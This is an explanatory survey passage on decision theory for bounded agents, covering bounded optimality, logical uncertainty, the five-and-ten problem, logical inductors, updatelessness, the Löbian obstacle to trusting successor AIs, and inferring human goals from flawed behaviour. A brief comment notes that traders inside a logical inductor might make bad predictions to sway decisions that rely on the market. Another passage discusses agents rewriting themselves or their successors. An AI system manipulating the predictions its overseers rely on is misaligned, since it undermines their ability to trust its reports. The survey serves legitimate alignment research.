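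A machine might have to choose thousands of times between a known payment and a bet on a digit of pi, with a different digit each time. One program computes the digit if its position is below one million, and otherwise bets only if the known payment is less than 50 cents. It never works out whether computing a digit is worthwhile, but it could easily do better than a program that does. The best program may also be untidy. Russell and Subramanian cite Daniel Dennett, who discusses how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students and concludes that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

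"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" shows how to construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. It also defines a weaker standard, which a program meets, roughly, if it would do as well as the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

The main objection to bounded optimality is that somebody still has to find the program. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that bounded optimality moves the decision from the agent to its designer, and that designing such agents is hard in general. The problem arises even in the choice between the single bet and 60 cents. "Take the bet" and "take the 60 cents" are both tiny programs, and the first is optimal if the digit is 1, the second if it is 0. The designer therefore can't use bounded optimality to choose between them without knowing the digit, just as the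 agent couldn't use the standard theory.

A defender could reply that a designer, unlike the agent, can spend months on a program that will make millions of decisions, so the effort per decision is small. That is a good practical reason to do some of the thinking in advance. But the regress starts again with designers, because they are bounded agents too. They can't know how every possible program would score, so they need credences about that, and they have to decide when to stop looking for a better program.

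### Inferring impossible worlds from choices

Lipman avoids the regress by using decision theory to describe agents rather than to advise them. In his example, an agent chooses between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit is not 1. The standard theory represents an option by what it pays in each possible state of the world. The digit is the same in every logically possible state, so the box pays $200 in all of them, and the theory can't distinguish it from a gift of $200. Yet someone with a credence of 0.1 in each digit might reasonably prefer a certain $100 to a box that they think has a 10% chance of being empty.

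One solution would be to add impossible states to the theory and change nothing else, but Lipman objects that this would demand even more of the agent. Allowing ten values for each of the first 10,000 digits requires at least 100,000 states, and the agent would need preferences among all possible bets on those states. It would also need sensible preferences given impossible information, such as that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

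Lipman starts instead from the agent's preferences among ordinary options and how those preferences change with the information it receives. He counts two statements as different pieces of information even if they are logically equivalent, so the agent may react to them differently. He then constructs the states that the agent seems to consider possible. If the agent prefers the $100 to the box, there must be a state in which the box is empty. His axioms, which he describes as very weak, are the conditions that preferences must meet to be represented as expected utility over these states.

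Lipman avoids a regress because he doesn't claim that the agent performs any of these calculations. The theorist uses them to represent whatever the agent manages to do, so the theory can't be used to decide whether to compute the digit. Its conditions are also so weak that it can describe a great deal of bad reasoning as easily as good reasoning.

### A choice that no omniscient agent can make

Omniscience can also be contradictory, no matter how much computing power an agent has. The clearest case is the choice, mentioned earlier, between 50 cents and an option that pays $1 only if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues call it the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*.

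Suppose that an agent knows every logical truth, always takes the better option and never acts at random. It must choose between 50 cents and another option, which is worth $1 if the agent is going to take the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. What its program will output is a logical truth, so the agent knows what it will choose. If it is going to take the 50 cents, it knows that the other option is worth $1, so it takes the other option. If it is going to take the other option, it knows that option is worth nothing, so it takes the 50 cents. Each assumption leads to its opposite, so no such agent can exist. This paradox comes from assuming that the agent has already finished thinking, whereas Savage suspected that allowing for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox.

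The offer is artificial, but games between agents that reason about each other have the same features. It is also a problem for a common standard for learning agents, which requires them to eventually earn almost as much per round as the best fixed option would have earned. Suppose an agent gets the offer every day. If it always takes the 50 cents, the other option would have paid $1 each day, so the agent falls short by 50 cents a day. It can cut the shortfall to 25 cents a day by taking the other option on alternate days. No other pattern does better by this standard, but the agent earns nothing on those days, so its income halves. An agent could meet the standard by using a source of randomness that the offer doesn't depend on, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality requires this.

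### The five-and-ten problem

Dropping omniscience doesn't remove every problem of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant describe the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program and spends some time looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more than the $10 would, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

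With enough time, the agent always finds such a proof, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If the axioms prove that if a statement P is provable then it is true, they also prove P. Here P is the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof and take the $5. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a false claim implies anything. So if P is provable, it is true. The axioms can prove this conclusion, so by Löb's theorem they prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

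If the agent had stopped searching early, it would have taken the $10. Good's theorem seems to imply that reasoning can't make a choice worse if it uses no resources, but the theorem assumes that each possible world determines what every option would pay, including those the agent doesn't take. This agent relies on "if … then" statements, which are automatically true when the "if" part says the agent takes an option it in fact rejects.

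Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. An agent certain that it will take the $5 could try to calculate its expected utility given that it takes the $10, but this means dividing by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero. Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour avoids this, but doesn't ensure that its expectations are reasonable. For instance, an agent might believe that it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect disaster on that path and always go left.

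Another repair is to make the agent try each option at random from time to time. This often works, but a random act can have different consequences from a settled policy. A security guard who occasionally stole at random might find that it paid. But an employer who could read the guard's program would not hire a guard who stole as a matter of policy. (A later section discusses agents that choose their policies before learning the relevant logical facts.)

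The five-and-ten problem is easy from outside, because a designer can compare a program that takes the $10 with one that takes the $5 and install the first. Bounded optimality makes the same comparison, which is a point in its favour. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the designer has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. An agent that is part of the world can't observe how outcomes depend on its choice in the same way.

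### Learning which predictions to trust

In Oesterheld and colleagues' own theory, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, and it must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects. Neither requirement involves the reward a rejected option would have given.

The agent considers every hypothesis that a program can compute within a set time limit, and it tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the hypothesis's predictions by a total that grows without limit.

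Suppose the choice between the bet and 60 cents is repeated, with a more remote digit each time. One hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 90 cents. About half the digits are 1s, so the rewards fall short of this prediction by an average of 40 cents per test, and the agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis. Another hypothesis recommends the certain payment and predicts 60 cents, which is always correct. Unless the agent can predict the digits, it must therefore learn to take the certain payment almost every time.

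The theory also avoids the regress. Suppose the agent has a third option, to pay for the digit and then choose. If the price is below 20 cents, some hypothesis will recommend this option and correctly predict an average of more than 60 cents. The agent will therefore learn to buy the digit without calculating what thinking is worth.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues give each hypothesis an account. In each round, the agent follows the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward its account can cover. The agent then deducts the predicted reward from that account and adds the actual reward. Every account also receives a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) dollars for hypothesis number i in round n. Each account's total allowance grows without limit, so even a hypothesis with a bad record eventually gets another test. But over the first million rounds, all the allowances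 together come to about $24, and the agent's total overestimate can't exceed that.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Without the extra time, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a higher reward. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis. An agent can therefore be rational in this sense only relative to programs weaker than itself.

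Other theorems give lower bounds on the rewards the agent learns to obtain. If one option always gives at least a certain reward, and a quick program can identify both the option and the amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. This protects it from Dutch books in the long run. If an option's rewards look random to every program with the agent's computing power, the agent's average reward will be at least the average for that option.

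Agents of this kind can also play against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can learn to cooperate. More generally, the agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself, but the theory doesn't predict which pattern they will settle on.

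The theory's guarantees apply only in the long run, so they don't help the executor of the will, who has only one house to assign. The agent also considers only the reward from its current choice. Given a choice between 60 cents and 50 cents plus a faster method for computing later digits, it would learn to take the 60 cents. This is a serious gap because a lot of thinking is useful only for later decisions.

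### Which decision rules a bounded agent can compute

Recent work on computational complexity shows how hard it can be to follow the standard theory even approximately. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that knows how a signal was produced and has to decide how to act on it. Suppose a doctor knows exactly how a diagnostic program turns a patient's condition and some random noise into a test result. To decide whether to treat the patient, the doctor has to work out how likely the result would be if the patient were ill and how likely it would be if the patient were healthy. The doctor's uncertainty about those likelihoods is purely logical.

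Liu proves that no polynomial-time method makes the best choice for every such program and every result, unless one choice is best whatever the patient's condition. The proof encodes a hard question in the diagnostic program, namely whether more than half of the ways of assigning "true" and "false" to a formula's variables make the formula true. Liu constructs a program for which one choice is best after a certain result if the answer is yes, and another if the answer is no. A fast method for always making the best choice would therefore answer every question of this kind quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The proof works even when there are only two possible results.

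Settling for an approximation helps only to a limited extent. Suppose that a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.5, and that half of all patients are ill. A doctor who ignores the test and treats everyone gets at least 50% of the best achievable value after any test result, and at least 75% on average. Under similar assumptions about complexity, Liu shows that no fast method without random choices can guarantee more than 50% after any result, or more than 75% on average, for every diagnostic program.

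The problem is easier if there are not too many possible results and the doctor needs only good average performance, with high probability. The doctor can then run the program many times on simulated patients, count how often each result appears, and choose accordingly. Liu also stresses that the impossibility results are about the worst case, and that particular tests may have structure that makes them easier to interpret. How often the hard cases arise in practice is an open question, but someone who doesn't want the doctor to understand a result could design the program to make it hard to interpret.

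Learning can be feasible if the agent aims for a lower standard. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly picks an option and sees the outcome. Each hypothesis specifies only the possible average outcomes for each option, and an adversary can choose any of them. The hypotheses can therefore leave out much of how the world works, as they must when the agent is smaller than its world. The learner aims to do almost as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis and always picked the option with the best guaranteed average.

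For one class of these problems, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time method whose total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If there are a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory covers many more kinds of choice but has no comparable guarantee about how quickly the agent's choices improve. In 2025, Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on the shortfall for a broader range of problems but did not address how much computation the learner would need.

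Kosoy and Pathak can solve only a narrow class of problems, in which the options and the outcomes each form a ball and the constraints and rewards are linear. If the outcomes instead form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, finding the best option is NP-hard, even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis and exactly how much each outcome is worth. This means that no polynomial-time method can solve the problem unless P = NP.

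## Planning for a later self or a successor that has reasoned further

An agent often makes a plan that it will carry out only after it has reasoned further. By then it may have worked out facts that make the plan look like a mistake, even if the plan was good when the agent made it. The same problem can arise when an agent builds a more capable successor to act for it.

### A bet on a digit that the agent will later compute

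The clearest case is the logical version of *counterfactual mugging*, a problem Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. This version replaces the original coin toss with a distant digit of pi, which the agent can't compute today but will be able to compute tomorrow. If the digit is even, a highly reliable predictor will ask the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor will give the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

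Today the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each answer. A policy of paying is therefore worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. Tomorrow the agent computes the digit and finds it is even. Paying would then lose $100 and gain nothing. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compares this to being asked to pay because 2+2=4. After a coin toss, the agent could reflect that the coin might have landed the other way, but the digit could never have been odd.

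The same essay describes a variant in which refusing is harder to defend. An AI that can't compute the digit has to write a program that can. The program will receive the predictor's offer, and the AI will get the proceeds. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI with a credence of 0.5 would accept. It would therefore write a program that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even, although it would itself refuse in the program's place.

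In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen explains the conflict as a change in what the agent cares about. How much a possible world counts in a decision depends on both its utility and the agent's credence in it. When the agent learns that the digit is even, the worlds where it is odd stop counting. The agent's utility function hasn't changed, but the agent now makes different trade-offs, much as if its goals had changed. Its earlier self therefore has a reason to rewrite the agent so that it will pay anyway.

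### Choosing from a standpoint of ignorance

An *updateless agent* follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. It pays the $100 because paying was the better policy when its credence was 0.5. Wei Dai proposed this approach in 2009, originally to handle uncertainty about observations.

Updateless agents can still learn. In the discussion of Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes learning as reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted. In an example from *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, the agent should pay in the mugging, but if someone offers it an ordinary bet on the same digit, it should compute the digit and use the answer. A single policy can include both instructions.

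The difficulty is deciding how ignorant the agent should be when it chooses the policy. Paying has a positive expected value whenever the credence in "odd" is above 1/101. Suppose an agent fixed its credences before learning any arithmetic, and gave 2+2=5 a credence of 0.02. It would then agree to pay $100 because 2+2=4, provided the predictor would have given it $10,000 if 2+2 had been 5. If it had instead fixed its credences after computing the digit of pi, it would refuse to pay in the original problem. The right starting point seems to lie in between, but nobody has a satisfactory account of where.

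A logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything, so they are a poor starting point. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call them "terrible". If the credence in "odd" happened to be 0.005 on the first day, paying would have an expected value of −$49.50. An agent bound by that credence would always refuse to pay, even after realizing that 0.5 would have been more sensible.

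*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes running a logical inductor for a short time and using its credences to choose a policy for how to use the credences of an inductor that runs for longer. This works for several standard problems, but the result depends heavily on the length of the first run. If it is too short, the credences are nearly arbitrary, and if it is too long, the inductor has already computed the digit.

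Benson-Tilsen's open problem is to find a *thin logical prior*, a set of starting credences that an agent can use to choose policies without absorbing new logical facts. The prior has to be easy enough to compute, but it must also let the agent predict each policy's consequences and benefit from later calculations. It may include some logical facts from the start. The agent would refuse to pay when the outcome depends on those facts, but no earlier self would have disagreed.

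Logical inductors don't provide a thin prior, because they learn facts without receiving them as evidence. A trader computes the digit and trades on the result, and the price moves from 0.5 to nearly 1. The market never received the digit as an observation, so an updateless agent has no observation to set aside. The market also doesn't then provide a reasonable estimate of what its prices would have been if the calculation had come out differently. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that ran into a related problem. Its agent was uncertain about which logical theory it was in, rather than about the results of calculations.

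Demski and colleagues hope that a bad starting point need not do lasting damage. They describe a mugging with a biased coin, in which the agent has to pay $10 on heads and can receive $100 on tails. Every degree of bias is equally likely, and the predictor shows the agent some practice tosses first. If there are 20 practice tosses and all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 21/22, and paying loses $5 on average.

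Whether an updateless agent pays depends on how the predictor decides about the $100. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those 20 heads, the best policy is to take them into account and refuse. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the tosses it did see and pay. So an updateless agent uses what it has learned unless it has a reason not to.

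Demski and colleagues want agents to treat logical facts the same way, but they don't yet know how to achieve this. This is partly because thinking longer changes an agent's credences without giving it a clear-cut observation, such as a coin landing heads.

### Whether the agent should pay

Some critics doubt that the problem makes sense. As a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out, an agent that checks an odd digit will find that it is odd, so there may be no fact about what it would have done after correctly verifying that the digit was even. We can avoid this objection by having the predictor decide before anyone can compute the digit, so that nobody has to imagine a false result in arithmetic. The predictor estimates how likely the agent is to pay if the digit turns out to be even, and sets aside the $10,000 with that probability. A policy of paying is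 still worth about $4,950.

Soto's objection is more serious. He agrees with Yudkowsky that an updateless agent can learn, but objects that the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions will depend on what it learns. No rule gets this right for every set of starting credences. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who expects the other to give way may commit to going straight before thinking any further. If both do, they crash, and further thought can't help because they have already committed.

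Logical muggings in their pure form are probably too rare to matter, but people often make agreements before doing a relevant calculation. Suppose two hospitals know all of next month's bookings, but neither has run the long calculation that would show which of them will run out of beds. They agree that the one with beds to spare will take the other's extra patients. One hospital's scheduling program then finishes the calculation, which shows that its hospital will be giving up beds. If the program's only objective is to serve that hospital's patients, keeping the agreement now looks like a pure loss.

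A contract with penalties would hold the program to the agreement without requiring a new theory of choice. This supports a compromise that one participant suggests in the discussion of Soto's essay, in which agents update on calculations but not on observations. These agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would lose out in some logical muggings, but could often protect themselves with binding commitments.

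Soto replies that there is no sharp distinction between calculations and observations, and that an agent would have to choose its commitments before thinking much about them. The second point is true, but it applies equally to an updateless agent's choice of policy, so it gives no reason to prefer updatelessness.

Philosophers who study planning argue instead that an agent can refuse to pay without being inconsistent. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do later and plans accordingly. It knows that it will refuse, so it never makes a plan that it fails to carry out. In the same discussion, Wei Dai responds that before learning the result, such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could. It therefore doesn't endorse its own way of choosing. The two sides disagree about whether this makes the agent irrational, so the argument won't persuade someone who thinks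 it doesn't.

*Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) gives a newer defence of updatelessness. It rejects the common compromise that paying is the best policy and refusing is the best action, which would mean the two sides are answering different questions. Demski argues that an agent's decisions should normally serve a shared purpose, and that good advice should not set them against one another. He recommends judging a way of choosing as a designer would, by how well agents that use it do on average, and agents that pay do better by that standard.

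Demski concedes that someone has to supply an updateless agent's starting credences and decide which mathematical truths to include. He also tentatively allows an agent to refuse to pay if its goal is to do well in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be. This seems the most useful way to frame the dispute, because the decision to pay then depends partly on the agent's goal. A designer can choose whether to give an agent this goal, but has to do so before knowing what the agent will discover.

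### Trusting a better reasoner

An agent that builds a successor better at reasoning than itself can't work out in advance everything the successor will conclude. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that calls this the *Vingean principle*. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Reasoning about such a successor in more general terms is called *Vingean reflection*.

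Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but knowing how it searched through possible lines of play gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be effective at it.

Expected utility theory represents this kind of trust badly. A logically omniscient agent would already know what its successor would compute, so it would never have to trust a calculation it hadn't done. Fallenstein and Soares therefore review models in which agents use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They don't expect real agents to rely entirely on proofs, but they consider formal proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

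### Why an agent cannot certify its equal

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. To approve the successor without checking each of its actions, the agent has to prove that any action the axioms prove safe really is safe. This requirement looks modest, since the agent relies on the same axioms whenever it acts.

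But for an action such as opening the gates of a dam, the agent would have to prove the statement "if the axioms prove that opening the gates is safe, then opening the gates is safe". By Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, any axioms that prove this statement also prove that opening the gates is safe. The same argument works for every other action, so an agent that could approve its successor in this general way could prove that every action was safe, including disastrous ones.

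This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains, an agent of this kind can only trust another whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own. Designers usually want the opposite, with each successor a stronger reasoner than the last. Suppose we take a set of axioms T₀ and add the principle that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses the result, T₁, can approve a successor that uses T₀. Adding the same principle about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve one that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈, but after a hundred successors the added principles run out.

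One way around the obstacle is to require less than general approval. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can still establish properties of the whole system. This seems practical for particular properties of a program, but someone must be able to state each property precisely, and "pursues the goal well" is much harder to state than "never deletes this file". *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a toy program that accepts successors it can prove safe but can't prove its own safety. A small change to the set-up lets it prove that too.

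Another way to avoid the problem is to give up certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore be highly confident that its successor's conclusions are correct, even though it can't prove this.

### How far a logical inductor trusts itself

Logical inductors do trust their later credences in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, an inductor's current credence in a sentence matches its expected credence on a later day. For the digit of pi, a credence of 0.5 in "even" might reflect equal chances that the later credence will be close to 1 or close to 0.

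A trader could profit if this failed. Suppose a share in some sentence costs 40 cents today, but the market's expected price for it a year from now is 60 cents. The trader buys the share and also sells, for 60 cents, a promise to pay in a year whatever the share then costs. After a year, the trader sells the share and pays out the proceeds, keeping a profit of 20 cents whatever the later price is.

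A related theorem covers what the inductor should believe if it learns only that its later credence in a sentence will be above 0.9. Its current credence, given that information, should be at least about 0.9. (The theorem has to blur the threshold slightly because of sentences like "next year's credence in this sentence will be below 0.9", which are false whenever that credence is above 0.9.)

These guarantees, like a logical inductor's others, hold only in the limit. In response to Benson-Tilsen, one commenter argues that an inductor's judgements may be untrustworthy at finite times, even after it has had plenty of time to learn the relevant facts. Some traders might be programs with their own aims that make bad predictions to influence decisions that rely on the market.

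An agent can also trust its later self's beliefs without endorsing its choices. In the mugging, today's agent can be certain that tomorrow's agent will be right about the digit and still want it to pay the $100, so self-trust doesn't resolve the original conflict.

Demski and colleagues address choices directly. They say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They first consider an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once, in a world where outcomes depend only on behaviour. This agent has nothing to gain by modifying itself, since it could choose a policy that produces the same behaviour without the modification. But it has to decide all its future actions in advance, which no realistic agent could do.

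A second theorem covers an agent that chooses each action as the need arises and knows in advance only the rule it will use. This is closer to the Vingean principle, but it requires a strong assumption. The agent's estimate of the value of its later choice must be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew which option was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

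*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens that assumption by using Oesterheld and colleagues' agents, which learn which predictions to trust. Under further conditions, the agent's errors average out to zero over time, and so does any apparent advantage of modifying itself. This is progress, but a long-run average offers little protection against a single irreversible change. As Demski and colleagues point out, an agent can't learn how good a permanent modification is by trying it, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

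### Making a goal last

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that can change its own goals would do so. It concludes that this ability is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. Logical learning can still disrupt such an agent's plan, because working out a fact can change which outcomes count in its decisions without changing its utility function.

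Telling the agent to ignore its later conclusions would be worse. The hospital wants its scheduling program to respond at once if it discovers that two admission rules conflict, but not to abandon the agreement about beds when it discovers which hospital will benefit. Both are logical discoveries, and an objective that mentions only the hospital's patients gives the program no reason to treat them differently. Without a good thin prior, the designer has to handle such cases one by one, for example by including the agreement in the objective.

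That is harder to do for a successor whose discoveries the designer can't anticipate. The designer has to rely on general evidence, such as how the successor reasons and how well it has done on questions that people can check. Abram Demski has recently turned to this kind of trust. His profile on the website of MATS, a research mentoring programme, describes a model in which one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the progress of AI. The aim is to find out when one inductor should trust the other. People could in principle check an AI's answer about a digit of pi by calculating it themselves, but they may have no comparable way to check its conclusions about what their own goals imply.

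## Inferring goals from people who have not worked out their own values

Designers who can't write down everything people want can try to have a machine infer it from what people do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm searches for the goal that best explains someone's choices. This works well when the person knows how to pursue the goal, but bounded agents often don't, and their mistakes can look like evidence of a different goal.

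In Schwarz's example, a chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player may have wanted to lose, perhaps to encourage a child. They may have wanted to win but put the bishop on the wrong square. Or they may have wanted to win and not seen the reply. The move is the same in all three cases, but a helper should keep quiet in the first, let the player take the move back in the second, and point out the reply in the third.

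### Random slips and failures of reasoning

Most algorithms for inferring goals assume that people usually pick better options but sometimes make random mistakes. In the standard version, *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that choices are completely random when β is 0 and approach perfection as β grows. If β is 1 and one of two options is better by 2 units of utility, the person picks that option about 88% of the time.

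Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, which is a fair description of putting a bishop on the wrong square, but failures of reasoning are systematic. A player who doesn't see the opponent's reply tends to make the same losing move whenever the position comes up. Suppose the player has two moves available and makes the losing one eight times out of ten. Boltzmann rationality can give that move a probability of 0.8 only if it has the higher utility, so on this evidence the algorithm infers that the player prefers to lose. If the algorithm also observes games in which the player tries to win, it can reconcile the two only by lowering β, which treats the player as careless everywhere.

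*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent in a maze. The agent goes to an orange star rather than a blue one, unless the route to the orange star is harder to find. The best route isn't any longer in that case, so the utilities haven't changed. Boltzmann rationality depends only on those utilities, so it can't explain why the agent switches.

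*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower β wherever a cognitive bias is likely, so that the algorithm relies less on doubtful choices. But a low β models a choice as close to random, which doesn't fit a player who misses the same reply every time.

### Why behaviour fits any goal

A better model of people's mistakes would help, but behaviour alone can't show which model is right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a goal and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the goal into behaviour. It shows that even if an algorithm knew what the person would do in every possible situation, any goal would fit, because for every goal there is some planner that turns it into exactly that behaviour.

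For the chess player, at least four accounts predict the same moves.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| To win | Searches a few moves ahead, misses some replies, and picks the move that looks best |
| To lose | Searches in the same way, but picks the move that looks worst for its goal |
| To make exactly the moves the player makes | Always picks the best move for its goal |
| None | Follows a fixed rule for what to do in each position |

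Preferring the simplest account can't tell us whether the player wants to win or lose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every account in the table has to reproduce the player's moves, so none can have a program much shorter than the shortest one that does only that. The last two accounts add almost nothing to such a program, so they are about as simple as an account can be. The account in which the player wants to lose is the sensible account with two minus signs added, one to the goal and one to the planner, so the two are about equally simple.

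Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the last two, because it has to specify how large each human bias is and when it applies. Without this conjecture, simplicity still fails to pick out the sensible account, though it might not favour the absurd ones. They also show that considering running time doesn't solve the problem.

People nevertheless attribute goals to each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they did not get from observation alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, that people make fairly good use of limited computing power. This is a good reason to reject the second account, since searching carefully for a good move and then playing the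 worst one would waste the search.

It doesn't rule out the third account, in which the player wants to make exactly those moves and does so perfectly with hardly any effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly note that a utility function can fit any sequence of actions by giving a utility of 1 to only that sequence. An algorithm therefore needs assumptions about goals as well as reasoning, such as that people who enter chess tournaments usually want to win. These assumptions can be reasonable, but designers have to choose them.

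It might also help to look at how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. But we would have to know which variable stands for that estimate, and this is much harder to find out in a human brain.

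### Modelling the limits directly

With suitable assumptions, algorithms can learn something about both a person's goals and their faults. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In one example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop on two days out of three. On the other day, it takes a long route to a vegetarian café that avoids passing another branch of the doughnut shop. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because someone who prefers it but is easily tempted has a reason to take the detour.

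Of 50 people asked the same question, 54% said that the agent preferred the café. This is weak support for the model, since the margin of error was 7 percentage points. The survey also tests only whether the model agrees with human judges, who may be wrong.

Jacob and colleagues model limited search, which is closer to the chess player's problem. They assume that a person runs a search that can stop at any time, and they infer both the person's goal and when the search stopped. In mazes with simulated agents, their model predicted 44% of moves correctly, compared with 20% for Boltzmann rationality. The model recovered the agents' search limits almost perfectly, so the researchers attribute the remaining errors to mistakes about the agents' goals, specifically how much the agents valued each exit.

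In real chess games, the model inferred longer searches for stronger players and for games with more time. But it predicted only 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for the best earlier method, and it assumed that every player was trying to win.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, also assume that the goal is known. Their simulated drivers plan as if some objects were not there. One driver tends to ignore ice, and so crosses two icy patches about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues tried to explain this with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the driver sees the ice and may enjoy driving on it. Under the best fit, the driver crossed the first patch, mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the destination. When they modelled attention instead, they could usually infer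 what drivers ignored, although they haven't yet tested the method on human drivers.

People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who starts badly but whose choices become, on average, almost as good as always taking the best option. The observer can do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's last choice was the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the learner's preferences. Someone who tries a few genres and settles on thrillers might never show whether they prefer comedies to horror films.

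The observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing every option, and how often they choose each one comes to reflect its true value. But in both cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the person finds out how good each choice was. A voter or a hospital manager may never find out most of the consequences of a decision.

Difficult decisions can make a person's preferences easier to infer. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the probability of illness is above 20%. This implies that the doctor considers a missed illness four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. An observer who saw only clear-cut cases could not learn this ratio. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an observer can identify such a trade-off exactly, even if the person doesn't make the best possible decisions.

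### Differences that people don't notice

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two responses is better, then fitting a score to each response. They usually assume Boltzmann rationality, under which an even split of votes means the responses are equally good. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that votes can also split evenly when one response is much worse in a way that few people notice, such as a subtle error in fluent prose.

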